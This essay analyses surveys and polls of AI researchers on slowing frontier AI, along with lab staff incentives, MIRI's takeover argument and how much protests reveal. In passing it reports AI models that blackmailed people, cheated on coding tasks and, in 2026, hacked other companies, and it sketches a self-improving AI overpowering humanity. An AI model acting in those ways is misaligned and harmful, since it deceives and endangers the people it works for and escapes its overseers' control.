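| November 2026 | AI researchers | Do you favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development? | More than half did |

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, took the newest result as a sign that unease about the pace had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. But slowing and stopping are very different demands, and a majority who favor one or the other could include few people who want a stop. Most AI researchers also don't work on safety.

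The largest survey is older and predates reasoning models and most of today's agents, so it is a poor guide to opinion in 2026. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from only about 4% of those invited. Of those respondents, 77% worked at universities or research organisations. The table's figures on speed come from Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The 40% who disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible could include people who were happy with its speed in 2024, so that figure can't be read as support for a slowdown.

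O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what one thing worried them most about AI, and only 3% named existential risk. The researchers consider this a corrective to the attention such risks get. But the 3% excludes anyone whose second-greatest fear was extinction, and the researchers counted worries about alignment, superintelligence, unspecified safety problems and human disempowerment separately. Adding all of those brings the total to at most 12%, still a small minority.

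Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than the others to want it quickly. They were also more likely to worry most about existential risk or alignment (5% compared with 1%). Émile Torres and Ozy Brennan could both have predicted this, since doomers and accelerationists share the premise that AGI is coming. But about 95% of the respondents who thought AGI was inevitable worried more about something else.

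The closest thing to a direct answer from safety researchers is *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, also from 2024. Most of the alignment researchers surveyed supported pausing or slowing AI. They most often chose "somewhat disagree" in response to the statement that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI. Cameron Berg, who helped run the survey, said that about 80% of these researchers had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. So most respondents did this work for a living, but they answered two years before lab leaders called for a slowdown.

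The February 2026 survey went to people attending the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, their estimates of the risk ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers did not ask about a pause, but one respondent wanted "much more" effort on a slowdown or moratorium because the alternatives looked so fragile. When the organisers asked which kinds of work most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy came near the top, and only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research. That suggests many of these leaders doubt that research alone will be enough, but those who want more advocacy may not want it to be for a halt.

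A few of the comments support the goal claim. One respondent would not call it disempowerment if what people want still did much to shape events, "even if humans as they exist today aren't around". Another set aside futures in which people "deliberately empower a successor species" that keeps many of their values. Both attitudes resemble those Torres describes. But the organisers selected these comments as notable, so the comments don't show how common the attitudes are.

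Critics objected to the summit's guest list. One commenter thought the invitees represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another listed groups with different views, including MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic. An attendee replied that about half of those groups were decently represented. If the summit had too few people from PauseAI and MIRI, the survey probably understates safety researchers' fear and their opposition to the AI race.

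Because effective altruists have been accused of wanting both to speed AI up and to stop it, Denkenberger (2025) polled users of the movement's online forum in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*. Of 39 voters, 13% never wanted anyone to build AGI, 26% wanted some form of pause now, and another 21% would pause after a particular event, such as a major disaster. Just 5% wanted to accelerate AI, but only in a safer American lab. The combined 39% for a pause now or a permanent ban would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even if the voters were a random sample, but they were self-selected.

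Denkenberger also gave a reason why someone who fears extinction might oppose an immediate pause. If other threats to humanity's survival carry a risk of 0.1% a year, waiting a decade to build AI exposes people to about one percentage point of other risk. If AI built now carries a risk of 10%, the wait is worthwhile only if it brings that risk below 9%. Anyone who expects ten years of safety research to achieve much would expect it to do so easily. But a researcher who thinks alignment advances mainly by studying stronger models could doubt that a pause would reduce the risk that much.

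### The share of lab staff who signed in July

SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that everyone who signed the July statement at its launch worked at a company building frontier models. The companies included Thinking Machines and Inherent, a smaller London company, as well as the best-known labs. The number of signatories later passed 1,300, across nearly a dozen companies, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

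MIRI's governance team estimated in 2025 that the top companies employed about 5,000 technical staff. Dividing the 1,300 signers by that number gives 26%, which is almost certainly too high, because the labs have hired since then and some signers don't do technical work, such as Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The share would be 13% if 10,000 people could have signed and 6.5% if 20,000 could have, but both totals are guesses. A reasonable range is 5% to 25%, and the lower half seems more likely.

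The statement called for tools that would make a slowdown possible, so employees did not go on record against the race by signing it. When the statement's website listed 1,171 names, only 76 signers, about one in fifteen, had added a personal comment. One was Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, who wrote that even after three years of evaluating AI capabilities he had found the recent pace "a shock". The list of names doesn't show how many of the others signed for the same reason, or how many were safety researchers.

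### Why some critics keep quiet

Lab employees who want their company to stop have a lot to lose by saying so. Much of their wealth may be in its shares, and the price of Anthropic's shares has changed daily since the company listed on the stock market. Some people who left OpenAI may still be bound by agreements not to criticise it. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a researcher who annoys two or three of them may struggle to find similar work. According to Common Dreams, Jacob Coxon said that many of his colleagues privately feared superhuman AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade".

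A researcher who walks out alone in protest loses a job and barely slows the lab, whereas several hundred leaving together could halt its work. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* (2026) proposes that researchers at the leading American and Chinese labs pledge to walk out only if an agreed condition is met, so that nobody leaves alone. Signing the pledge still carries some personal risk, because an employer might find out.

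Lab researchers can talk about the danger of AI more easily than they can attack their employers. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, has said there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Evan Hubinger said much the same at Anthropic and kept his job. Lab staff who say nothing about extinction are therefore less likely to be hiding a fear of it than they were in 2023, but they may well be keeping quiet about what they think of their managers.

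Independent organisations have a different problem, because some of the field's donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a major funder of safety work, depends mainly on Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in the company in 2021, as did Jaan Tallinn, another longtime donor to the field. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Given the company's roots in effective altruism, safety groups have good reason to hope for some of that money, so a small nonprofit that denounces Anthropic may be criticising its future donors.

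Dan Hendrycks, whose organisation published the MisAnthropic Statement in November 2026, has said that some safety groups privately supported it but were afraid to sign. He has an interest in saying so, because hidden supporters make the statement look more popular, and outsiders can't check what the groups told him. Other groups may have refused because they disagreed with it. Still, the incentives he describes are real. If he is right, more organisations distrust Anthropic than the list of signatories suggests, and money from a frontier lab's investors and founders can discourage the lab's critics from speaking publicly even when nobody asks them to keep quiet. That would be uncomfortable for people who consider the safety field independent.

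### Why a few critics are heard everywhere

Press attention has the opposite effect, because reporters cover a researcher who resigns from Anthropic over the fate of humanity but not a colleague who has doubts and keeps working. Coxon's resignation reached a huge audience even though he was new to the company.

The organised campaign is also smaller than its coverage might suggest. In the fundraising post *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, a PauseAI group reported a staff of three and a projected annual budget of $440,000. That is little more than the salary Dave Karpf saw Anthropic advertise for one entry-level job. The group relies heavily on volunteers, so its budget understates its reach, but the group can't compete with the labs for people who want a well-paid career in AI safety.

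Journalists are drawn to people who demand a shutdown or predict extinction, while the pressures on lab staff and nonprofits silence many people with milder complaints. Newspaper readers therefore probably overestimate how many safety researchers agree with Yudkowsky and underestimate how many would welcome a slowdown.

### MIRI's standing among safety researchers

Yudkowsky is the best-known safety researcher but one of the least typical. Clara Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, reviewed his book with Soares in *More Was Possible* (September 2025). She credits him with founding the field and thinks most people in it probably chose the work because of him in some way, but she also describes his institute, MIRI, as "increasingly isolated". Many safety researchers agree with MIRI that AI might take over the world but disagree with it about how suddenly that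 could happen.

In MIRI's account, an AI that is good at AI research improves itself very quickly until it can defeat all of humanity. People then have one chance to align it, and they can learn little about how to do it from experiments on today's weaker models. Collier writes that most researchers do their current work because they expect future systems to resemble present ones closely enough for it to be useful. Yudkowsky told her that his argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in ability. She disagrees, because without such a jump, people should get several chances to notice a dangerous AI and correct their methods.

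The summit survey supports Collier's view of how unusual MIRI's pessimism is. Only nine of the 59 respondents put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 70% or more. MIRI's figure, unlike the respondents', assumes that somebody builds superintelligence, so the real gap is somewhat smaller than it looks.

MIRI has become less isolated in what it wants governments to do. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it long enough for the world to prepare. Collier had described the group's *AI 2027* scenario as relatively extreme, but as still giving people more chances than MIRI's does. Someone can therefore reject MIRI's story about a sudden takeover and still want a delay of well over a decade.

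### The case for working inside a lab

If today's models resemble tomorrow's, safety researchers have a strong reason to work at the labs that build the newest ones. A second reason is that a lab will fill the job anyway. Denkenberger thinks a safety-minded person doing safety work at a less careful lab probably does more good than harm, despite some risk that the job will corrupt their values. Another voter pointed out that an employee can later become a whistleblower.

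Most of the 27 voters in Denkenberger's other poll seem to have agreed. Between 67% and 74% thought it was acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity, and about half of those would accept work on making models more capable. So effective altruists leaned towards restraint as a policy but were quite permissive about careers. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because the first question was about what would be best and the second about what is permissible.

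The argument for joining a lab because it will fill the job anyway is weaker than it sounds. If the lab could hire someone just as good, the researcher adds little safety by joining. Otherwise, the researcher gives the company something valuable, and some of that value is commercial, since customers won't pay for agents that delete their files. Joining then reduces the danger only if the work makes models safer faster than it helps the company sell and improve them. This is hard to measure, especially for an employee who owns shares in the company.

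Lab hiring also affects safety work elsewhere. One respondent to the summit survey thought most AI safety fellowships "act as internship programmes for the labs". The respondent was fine with this but wanted more experienced people to found and lead independent organisations. If the best-trained newcomers go to Anthropic and DeepMind, fewer remain to test those companies' claims or advise a government on how to stop them.

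The case for working inside a lab is most convincing for someone who can name a decision they might change and has decided in advance what would make them resign. Someone who hasn't done this can treat almost any development at the company as a reason to stay, because a reckless lab seems to need careful people even more than a responsible one.

### People close to the field who favour speed

Some researchers with similar backgrounds have concluded that the fears are badly exaggerated. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, before founding Mechanize, a start-up that makes training environments for AI agents and hopes to automate the whole economy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world, and they treat Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the fullest statement of the case against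 them.

Barnett and colleagues object above all that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no theory anyone could test on existing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that training will produce alien motives, and they cite models that blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are human rather than alien. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Evolution can shape a brain only through genes, which contain nothing an animal learns during its lifetime, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They therefore expect developers to get roughly the behaviour they train for.

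They also don't accept that people will get only one try. They expect AI to spend a long time at a stage where, like Microsoft, it would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and where engineers can find and fix faults.

This is a good reply to anyone who is certain of doom, but it's less reassuring about a race, because fixing faults takes time and a company whose rivals are a few months behind has little to spare. The OpenAI agents that hacked other companies in 2026 are evidence for both sides. The misbehaviour appeared while people could still contain it, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but it came from a leading lab whose models had seemed friendly enough in conversation.

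In Denkenberger's polls, Barnett voted for neither regulating nor subsidising AI and thought it acceptable to work on making models more capable at one of the less safe labs. He noted that nobody else who had voted by then favoured acceleration as much. He also said his opposition to regulation was temporary. He wanted developers to be liable for harm and AIs to have economic rights, such as owning property, once AI agents became significantly better.

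The Mechanize founders are a counterexample to any claim that everyone from these circles opposes the race. They also give the origin claim some support, since they came up through much the same networks as people who want a halt. But they are in business because they reject the usual argument about extinction, so their enthusiasm is little evidence of where that argument leads. In the forum poll, people who wanted to pause AI also greatly outnumbered those who wanted to accelerate it.

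### How much one protest should change a reader's mind

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity was good evidence that he was sincere, but what a protest shows about the whole field is a separate question. An example with invented numbers can help answer it. Suppose a reader thinks two possibilities are equally likely. Either nearly all safety researchers share an ideology that supports the race, or the field is split and many of them oppose it. The reader then picks a safety researcher at random and finds that this person has publicly protested.

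| Kind of protest | Chance under one race ideology | Chance under a real split | Reader's belief in a split afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly, such as giving up most of one's savings | 1% | 10% | 91% |
| Cheap, such as signing a popular letter | 40% | 60% | 60% |

The protest that involves a large sacrifice is ten times as likely if the field is split as if it isn't, so it raises a reader's estimate of the probability of a split from 50% to 91%. The protest that involves little sacrifice is only one and a half times as likely, so it raises the estimate to 60%. It would take about six protests of the second kind to match one of the first, and only if the six people decided independently, which colleagues who sign the same letter usually haven't done.

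Journalists cover the researchers who protest, so readers don't see a random sample. In a field of 1,000 people, the table's figures imply about ten researchers who protest at personal sacrifice if safety researchers and lab leaders share one race ideology, and about a hundred if they are split. Newspapers would have somebody to interview in either case, so a single famous resignation should barely change a reader's view. The relevant measure is how many people protested this way out of all those who could have.

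Few figures allow that comparison. One is Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024. But not all of them left to oppose the race; Jan Leike, for example, moved to Anthropic.

Silence can also be evidence. If the randomly chosen researcher has not made a costly protest, the reader's belief in a split falls only from 50% to about 48%, because hardly anyone makes one even in a split field. If the researcher hasn't signed a popular letter, that belief falls from 50% to 40%. So we learn very little about what the field believes from the many safety researchers who kept their equity and stayed in their jobs. We learn somewhat more from an employee who read the July statement and chose not to sign, and fear of an employer is less likely than usual to explain that choice, since Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.
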